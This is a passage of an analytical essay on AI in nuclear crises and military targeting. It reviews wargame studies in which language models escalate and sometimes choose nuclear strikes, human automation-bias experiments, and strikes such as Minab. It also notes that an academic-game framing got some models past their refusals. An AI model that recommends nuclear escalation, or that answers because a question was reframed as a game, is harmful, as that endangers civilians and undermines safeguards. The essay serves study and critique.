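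If AI systems kept their accuracy in such tests, Hunter and Bowen's claim that machine learning cannot do this work would be hard to defend. High scores in the Metaculus Cup would be a poor reason to consult these systems in a crisis if their accuracy collapsed when the cases were new or the evidence was planted. No test can establish the base rate for nuclear attack itself. Any figure a system uses for it comes from somebody's assumptions, and a president who receives a warning of "90 per cent" needs to know those assumptions.

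## What language models do when they play leaders in simulated crises

A government can ask a language model what to do in a crisis, as well as what its rival will do next. Since 2024, researchers have tested what models would choose by having them play leaders, or leaders' advisers, in invented crises. In the best-known test, the models escalated readily and often used nuclear weapons, but in another, one of the same models almost never did. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers built the tests.

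### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assessed how far language models escalated conflict when they ran invented nations in a wargame. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Some justified their choices with arguments about deterrence and striking first.

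In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not model meaningful differences between opponents. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that the models' responses could be more aggressive, and notes that the game had no nuclear options. Developers have since replaced the models used in both experiments several times.

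### A nuclear tournament

In the study that has drawn the most attention, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

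In each turn, a model assessed the situation, its rival and its own abilities, and then forecast the rival's next move. It then chose a signal to announce and an action to take, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn.

A model chose its action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Limited nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target, scored 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scored 850.

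The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels on this scale. Each model has 14 results because a game against a copy of itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
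| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Claude threatened cities more often than the other models but never launched an all-out attack. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that its rival was about to strike. When Claude played a copy of itself, the game reached the nuclear level in four turns and ended in seven. The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

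Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. No model chose any of them during the tournament, though losing models sometimes reduced their violence. The mildest action taken was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne calls the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may make it easier for models to escalate than to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

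At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the escalation scale, which includes nuclear demonstrations, nuclear threats and limited nuclear use, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. A government that had learned to trust such a rival early in a crisis would underestimate it later. Claude's opponents made this mistake, although they could see its recent record.

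The models predicted consistent rivals fairly well but did badly when a rival changed its behaviour. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that its rival's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Claude had based its forecast on turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover, so this was a small case of distribution shift.

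### Deadlines, accidents and the scoring rules

GPT-5.2 changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, its median peak escalation score was 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, the median was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of its six results without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the results were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 1,000. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one.

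The change was therefore probably real, but the deadline may not have caused all of it, because Payne attached deadlines only to certain scenarios. The open-ended games were about wavering allies and rising powers. In one deadline scenario, Payne told the model that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, Payne told it that defeat would destroy the government and that "all options must be considered" in such a case, despite the nuclear taboo. Sentences like these could make a model escalate even without a deadline.

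Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two causes. He also notes that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline. This is evidence that the deadline was a cause, but it is much weaker than a controlled comparison would provide.

The table's figures for all-out war also need correcting. To represent mistakes and technical failures, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. This rule produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The model had chosen a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in one game and a final warning in the other.

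Payne states this clearly, but a critique on the LessWrong forum, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that his totals for each model still include the accidents. It counts 46 accidents in the 21 games, all of which made the action more aggressive. The table therefore shows what happened in the games, which was somewhat more aggressive than what the models chose.

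In one of the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical strikes and chose exactly that on the same turn, though Payne writes that it exploited its reputation for bluffing to strike when Gemini least expected it. The announcement could not warn Gemini, because the rules hid it until both sides had moved.

The most widely quoted result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. According to the LessWrong critique, no model chose actions at that level or higher more than 11 per cent of the time. Both figures can be correct, because a long game offers many chances to escalate. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. The 95 per cent may also include some games without nuclear use, because a threat against cities scores higher than limited use even if no weapon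 is fired. Payne records three cases in which a side made such a threat when the nuclear threshold had not been crossed.

The scoring helps to explain why no model conceded. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more forceful action, and a large enough lead won the game. In a real crisis, a concession might bring something in return, such as the rival's withdrawal, but Payne's scoring did not count such gains. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side could win by striking alone. The models did not see the scores, but they saw the results of earlier turns and could learn from them that more forceful actions gained territory.

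### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues replaced long games with multiple-choice questions. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI. Scale AI has a commercial interest in military AI, but its *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) argues that AI should not make nuclear decisions. The team has also released its scenarios and the models' answers for others to check.

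Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest were about arms control, whether to acquire nuclear weapons and how to respond when another state seeks them. The team varied which country made the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

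The escalation questions let models choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 per cent. Both are Chinese models. Almost all of the nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

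The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and this figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a military crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

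An agreement rate of 43 per cent can come from a fairly consistent model. If a model gives its most common answer 85 per cent of the time, five runs will all agree only about 44 per cent of the time. But a minister who asked that model once would have about a one-in-seven chance of getting something other than its usual recommendation, and would have no way of knowing. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. A supplier could remove most of it, but the minister would then be even less likely to notice that the model had been close to recommending something else.

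A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Caution in a crisis also did not always extend to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use varied widely with the country making the decision, from 31 per cent for North Korea to 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some governments do threaten early nuclear use, and the models sometimes cited a country's actual policy. But an American analyst might try to predict what North Korea will do by asking a model what it should do. The model would propose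 a nuclear option about three times as often as it would for the United States in the same situation. If that difference comes from North Korea's reputation and not its policy, the analyst will overestimate the danger.

The added sentences, which told the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, had a smaller effect. They raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. GPT-5.2's small response suggests that the mention of survival alone does not explain why its behaviour changed so much in Payne's deadline games. The deadline, the losses it had already suffered or the scoring may have mattered more, although a single multiple-choice question is a very different task from a long game.

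A list of options can also leave out what a model would otherwise recommend. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options did not allow.

### The same decision in Japanese

A model's advice on a nuclear strike should not depend on the language used. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether it does by having nine models advise an invented country, Alpha, in the last round of a board game. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival, Beta, had none, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model made the decision 30 times in each of three situations and four languages.

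When Alpha was winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing badly, language made little difference to how often Sonnet launched. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was winning, but it launched in every French and Portuguese run, compared with 53 per cent of the English ones. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

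Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when told to write its analysis in English and 37 per cent when told to write it in Japanese. The prompt was otherwise identical, so a poor translation cannot explain the gap.

The comparison also showed that the instruction to analyse the problem in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, an effect Touchent had not set out to test. A staff officer might add such an instruction simply to get a fuller report.

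In the English runs where Alpha was winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases in which its explanation used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Touchent does not claim that the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

The game format was partly a way around the models' safeguards. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A real government would ask the direct question, and some models might decline to answer it.

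All three studies included GPT-5.2. The model launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, reached the level of limited nuclear use in 64 per cent of its results in Payne's tournament, and chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. These figures measure different things, so none of them can be treated on its own as the model's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

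### Strategic reasoning or a familiar story

Payne believes the models were reasoning strategically. They built reputations and exploited them, considered what their rivals believed, and wrote about credibility and escalation without being told to use theories of either. On this view, they escalated because they had worked out that it would help them win.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest a simpler explanation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a great deal about escalation and little about restraint.

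Their explanation fits the language results, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons probably focuses more on the victims. It explains the differences between models less well. Claude and GPT-5.2 must have learned from many of the same books, yet their games against copies of themselves went in opposite directions. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training on human approval made GPT-5.2 more restrained, but he cannot check this from outside the company.

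The goals of the game are a third possible cause of the escalation. In a wargame described in War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers do not claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne's game, theirs let players invent their own moves.

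If goals are the cause, the models may be reasoning quite well towards a goal no sensible government would have. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the researchers supplied the judgement when they decided what counted as winning. Touchent's instructions, for example, gave the models no reason to care about Beta's population.

These explanations can all be partly true, but a government that wants advice has more need to know which changes to a question change the answer. A good strategist should take account of a real deadline, a stated objective and a country's forces, and should give the same advice in Japanese as in English, and when asked the same question twice. The models in these studies appear to respond to relevant factors, but several also change their answers because of irrelevant details.

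### Comparisons with people

Payne describes the models' rates of nuclear use as remarkably high by historical standards. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders have never faced his game's scoring rules, and he accepts that such a short record may make the nuclear taboo look stronger than it is. A comparison with people playing the same game would be better, but Payne did not include one. Jensen and colleagues did not ask experts to answer their questions, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large number of them.

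*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) includes human results, from groups of students at American universities who had taken part in four simulations. These covered a crisis over Taiwan and trade, rivalry in the Arctic, tensions in the Middle East and an American wildfire. Six models received the same briefings and choices as the students.

In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, which left out the wildfire, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. That is about the same as choosing at random, which would have matched the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time because each decision had three to six options. The low agreement does not mean that the models' choices were worse, since students are not crisis leaders and the researchers did not judge whose decisions were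 better.

The students and most of the models chose harsher actions in the second round, but the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. They rarely reasoned about how to beat an adversary. This counts against the idea that language models will treat every crisis as a Cold War confrontation.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tests eight models in a game about Greenland and compares their actions with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Unlike students, those governments faced real consequences. But researchers must decide which historical action corresponds to which move in the game, and a different matching could change the result.

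### From games to advice

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Officers are also starting to practise against models. In an exercise described in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. NSI's prompt made the model weigh its objectives against the risk of escalation. Without such a prompt, officers could face a model that never makes concessions and learn to expect none from Russia.

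The studies give a government good reason to distrust a single answer from a model. They also show that whoever writes the question can influence the advice, perhaps without meaning to. A staff officer might write that the country will lose a strait unless it acts by midnight, when midnight is only the time of the next cabinet meeting. If the model responds to deadlines as GPT-5.2 seemed to, it might recommend a much more dangerous action than it would have without that sentence.

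The studies cannot show how likely such advice is to cause a war. The models played against other models or answered questions alone, so no leader could reject a bad recommendation. A defence ministry would also give a model its own instructions and classified documents, and Jensen and colleagues say such a system needs separate testing. The results may also be out of date, since none of the models named in these studies was released after mid-2026. Older models still matter somewhat because institutions keep using them, as NSI's exercise shows.

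A more decisive test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could run the same crisis with and without a deadline, with and without an instruction to win, and in several languages. Some versions would let players bargain freely and reward concessions that ended the crisis. The researchers would record each model's choices separately from any accidents in the simulation, and would test both the newest models and the systems that ministries use.

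Such a test would need many more games than Payne's 21. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 100 games with each model to distinguish one that uses nuclear weapons in 40 per cent of games from one that uses them in 60 per cent. Experienced officials would also have to play the same crisis under the same rules, though they could play fewer games because their time is expensive. If they escalated as much as the models, the rules would be the more likely cause of the escalation. A government would have a strong reason not to ask the models what to do if the officials found a way out that the models kept missing.

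## Do people who receive machine advice still judge for themselves?

Unlike in those wargames, someone in a real government can overrule the models, so a bad recommendation from a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it. How often people accept advice is weak evidence of whether they have judged it. An officer who approves 98 of a machine's 100 recommendations may have examined them all and found two mistakes, or may have glanced at each and rejected two that looked odd. To tell the difference, a researcher has to plant wrong recommendations and see whether the officer treats them differently from the right ones.

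Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

### Why people defer or refuse

The simplest cause of deference is workload. Checking takes time and attention, and an officer with forty recommendations waiting has little of either.

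People also tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a system were wrong once in 200 recommendations and a proper check took ten minutes (both numbers are invented), an officer would spend about 33 hours checking, on average, to find one mistake. It would be understandable to give up after the first week, and on most days doing so would cause no harm.

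Disagreeing with a machine can also get an officer into trouble. An officer who follows an approved system into a mistake can blame the system, but one who overrides it has to defend a personal hunch. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him even though he was right. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A nervous reviewer may therefore do nothing, which lets the system fire if it is set to fire unless someone cancels, but stops it from firing if it has to wait for approval.

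The first assessment a person sees can shape how they interpret later evidence. A radar operator whose screen labels a track "hostile" may look for signs of an attack and explain away signs that it is an airliner. A colleague shouting "hostile" can have the same effect as the machine's label.

### Nine thousand people and some blurred aeroplanes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on AI advice in a national-security task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

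After giving each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice.

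People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25 per cent chance, against 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

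Switching is a poor measure of automation bias because it counts people who correctly took good advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice questions, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one described as thoroughly tested.

Participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

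### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment aged 25 or under who had attended university. Their main results use only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a printed guide.

When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets adopted it about 8 per cent of the time and the young civilians about 18 per cent. These rates are adjusted for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues also give lower rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but those are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

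The cadets also paid more attention than the young civilians to the adviser's quality. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it had not, and whether it was a person or an AI hardly mattered. Neither testing nor the type of adviser affected how often the young civilians switched. The cadets' behaviour is the best evidence in either experiment that people can take machine advice and still judge it.

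Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the result, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were far better at the task, scoring 77 per cent during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The statistical analysis adjusts for this difference but may not remove its whole effect. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

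The paper's other main finding is that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. The true rate could be much lower, because Kahn and colleagues recorded aversion whenever a participant received correct advice and did not switch. The experiment's design would produce about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice for the civilians and 524 for the cadets, and the analysis covers similar numbers, 1,592 and 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the correct answer and the AI agreed, and keeping that answer is not aversion. The true rate cannot be calculated from the published totals.

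Both experiments probably understate how much officers would defer in practice. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting system usually shows its classification first. Half the advice was wrong, and nobody told participants after each round who had been right, so they could not build up trust through a long run of successes. Participants could make errors of commission but not of omission, because the adviser never failed to give advice when it should have.

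The AI also answered only "friend" or "enemy", without giving reasons. A language model would add a page of reasons, which are much harder to check than whether a tail matches a picture. Those reasons might help a reader spot a mistake, or they might persuade the reader to accept an answer they would otherwise have rejected. Neither experiment can show which is more likely.

### The Tornado and the airliner

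Two military accidents show both kinds of failure. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both people aboard. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

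Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

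The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain had only a few minutes to decide and relied on their reports.

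The crew of the Vincennes misread the data that Aegis showed them about an aircraft while they were under stress. An early report that it was an F-14 probably influenced how they interpreted what followed. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. That description fits only loosely, because there is little sign that the crew understood the data and chose to trust themselves instead.

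An order to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado in Kuwait, but it would not have helped Flight 655, which might have been spared if the crew that fired on it had believed its own screens. Both crews expected an attack, started with a hostile label and had very little time to find evidence against it. Removing the crews would not have solved the problem in both cases either. Software that acted on the airliner's altitude and transponder code might have held fire, but the Tornado would still have been falsely classified.

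### The school at Minab

By 2026 American officers were using software to help choose targets in advance, as well as to identify approaching aircraft. Their main tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 sources of data for planning and targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. With a smaller staff, far fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake.

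On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account of the cause. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

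According to those officials, American intelligence still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school's land had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Staff fed the old classification into Maven, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

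The officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If the account is right, this was an error of omission, a kind the aircraft experiments could not test. Staff could make this error without believing a false statement by the AI, by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

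Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company has since added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. The new check may prevent another Minab, but it also gives staff a better reason to assume a target is sound when the software flags nothing.

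It is hard to tell how much difference AI made, because so much else went wrong. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, including from ten people to one at Central Command, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school. A slower process without AI would have started from the same wrong database entry and found the error only if somebody had looked at recent images or asked the analyst who had noticed the changes.

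Most of this account comes from news reports rather than official statements. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said publicly that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the campaign, but adds that no available reporting shows that an AI decided by itself to attack the school. Cooper's statement may well be true, and it is consistent with the unnamed officials' account, in which people approved the target without the information they needed to refuse it. Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

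A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion that month. It found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces hit the school and that the attack was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. In the mission's view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of striking a civilian site and acted recklessly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the mission considered the school the intended point of impact. The US State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

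The mission also differs from the officials in saying that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners had a recent and specific reason to strike, and the outdated database entry explains less of the failure.

The Pentagon has not released its own report, which could resolve this. In October officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and the department said the investigation was still under way. The cause was still officially unexplained on 22 November, when 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) summarised an article in The Atlantic about the secrecy around the war.

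### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about how the army used Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. According to the testimony, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target. Some sources said that reviewers often checked little more than whether the person was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

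An officer who spent 20 seconds checking each target could approve 180 an hour. If 10 per cent of those targets were wrong and the officer caught none of them, 18 of the approvals would be mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and attribute the problem to the confidence level that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. A system like Lavender gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score that makes a person a suspect. Lowering this cut-off produces more targets, and more of them are wrong.

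The two explanations can both be true, since a commander who wants more targets might lower the cut-off and leave less time to review each one. But in the first the human failure is that reviewers defer to the machine, while in the second alert reviewers could still approve many wrong targets because their commanders ordered them to ignore a certain amount of doubt. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures requiring staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants would cause harm even without automation bias. Training individual officers to be more sceptical would not correct those procedures.

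The public evidence is not enough to show which account is closer to the truth. The testimony came from people who said they had used the system, but they may not have been typical users. The army has an interest in denying the testimony and has not published records of how long reviews took.

### From targets to war decisions

A cabinet deciding whether to go to war could defer to a machine either more or less than a targeting cell does. Targeting officers can learn to trust a system because they use it every day, but no leader handles enough nuclear crises for that. A president would have to base trust on something else, such as the system's record in choosing targets or forecasting elections, which might reveal little about how well it would perform in the crisis. Leaders may also be less inclined to defer. They often have firm views about an adversary, and Horowitz and Kahn note that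 research on algorithm aversion finds people more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. A prime minister who has distrusted a rival for twenty years may ignore a correct assessment that the rival is bluffing.

A cabinet also has more advisers, which helps only if they reach their views separately. Suppose each of five advisers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a mistake in a machine's assessment. If they examine the evidence independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 per cent. If they all read the same summary, written by the same system, the chance could be close to 20 per cent. The president would hear five people agree and might reasonably, but wrongly, take this as strong confirmation.

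The lack of feedback is the most serious difference. The cadets did well partly because they relied more on an adviser that had passed extensive tests. Nobody can give a minister an equivalent record of how well a system judges a rival's intentions in an unprecedented crisis, so even a well-trained minister has little basis for deciding how much to trust it.

The findings on targets therefore apply best to the parts of a strategic decision that most resemble targeting. An officer in a warning centre who has minutes to rate a possible missile attack is under pressure similar to a Patriot crew's, and has probably seen the software perform well on thousands of routine days. The findings apply much less well to a cabinet with weeks to argue. The 8 per cent figure from West Point should not be applied to either case, because it depends on the task, the time available and how convincing the wrong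 advice is.

### An experiment with officials

Researchers would need to test experienced officers and officials working in teams to find out whether leaders' advisers still judge for themselves. Kahn and colleagues recommend studying mid-career and senior officers, and suggest using team experiments to examine the effect of official procedures. Each team would receive a file on an invented crisis. The file's author would decide in advance what the adversary intended and include enough evidence for a careful reader to work it out. A language model would supply assessments with written reasons. Most would be right, but some would contain the wrong conclusion and others would leave out a crucial fact, as the database did at Minab.

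The researchers would randomly give teams either ten minutes or a full day, and show them the model's assessment either before or after they had recorded their own. Other teams would work without the model, and some would receive the same text under a human analyst's name. If teams caught the planted mistakes in a day but missed them in ten minutes, the main problem would be speed. If they missed them in both cases, extra time would not be enough to restore their judgement. The researchers would also compare the teams' final answers with the model's, since answers worse than the model's would support the view that human review is the weak point.

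The main obstacle is that realistic mistakes are rare. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 175 wrong assessments in each condition to distinguish teams that accept 8 per cent of them from teams that accept 18 per cent. If the model were wrong one time in ten, each condition would require about 1,750 assessments. Making half the advice wrong, as in the aircraft experiments, would reduce the total to 350 per condition, but the teams would soon learn not to trust the model. Defence ministries could collect the larger number over several years by planting mistakes in exercises their staff already attend.

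## Does machine speed make a crisis harder to stop?

An experiment that gave teams either ten minutes or a day would show how time affects one side's judgement, but a crisis has at least two sides, and the time each one has depends partly on what the other does. People who warn of "flash wars", which automated systems would start before anyone could intervene, often treat three separate dangers as one. Leaders might have less time to deliberate. Two automated systems might react to each other in ways neither side designed. A government might strike early because it fears that a rival with faster systems will strike first. An extra hour would help leaders who need to think, but it might frighten a government that expects an attack within that hour.

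### Kennedy's thirteen days

In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, Jensen, Atalan and Macias wonder what the Cuban Missile Crisis would look like at machine speed. In the actual crisis, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy heard on the morning of the 16th. That day, he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the sites, and he said they would certainly take out the missiles. If he had needed to decide within an hour, he would probably have ordered an air strike.

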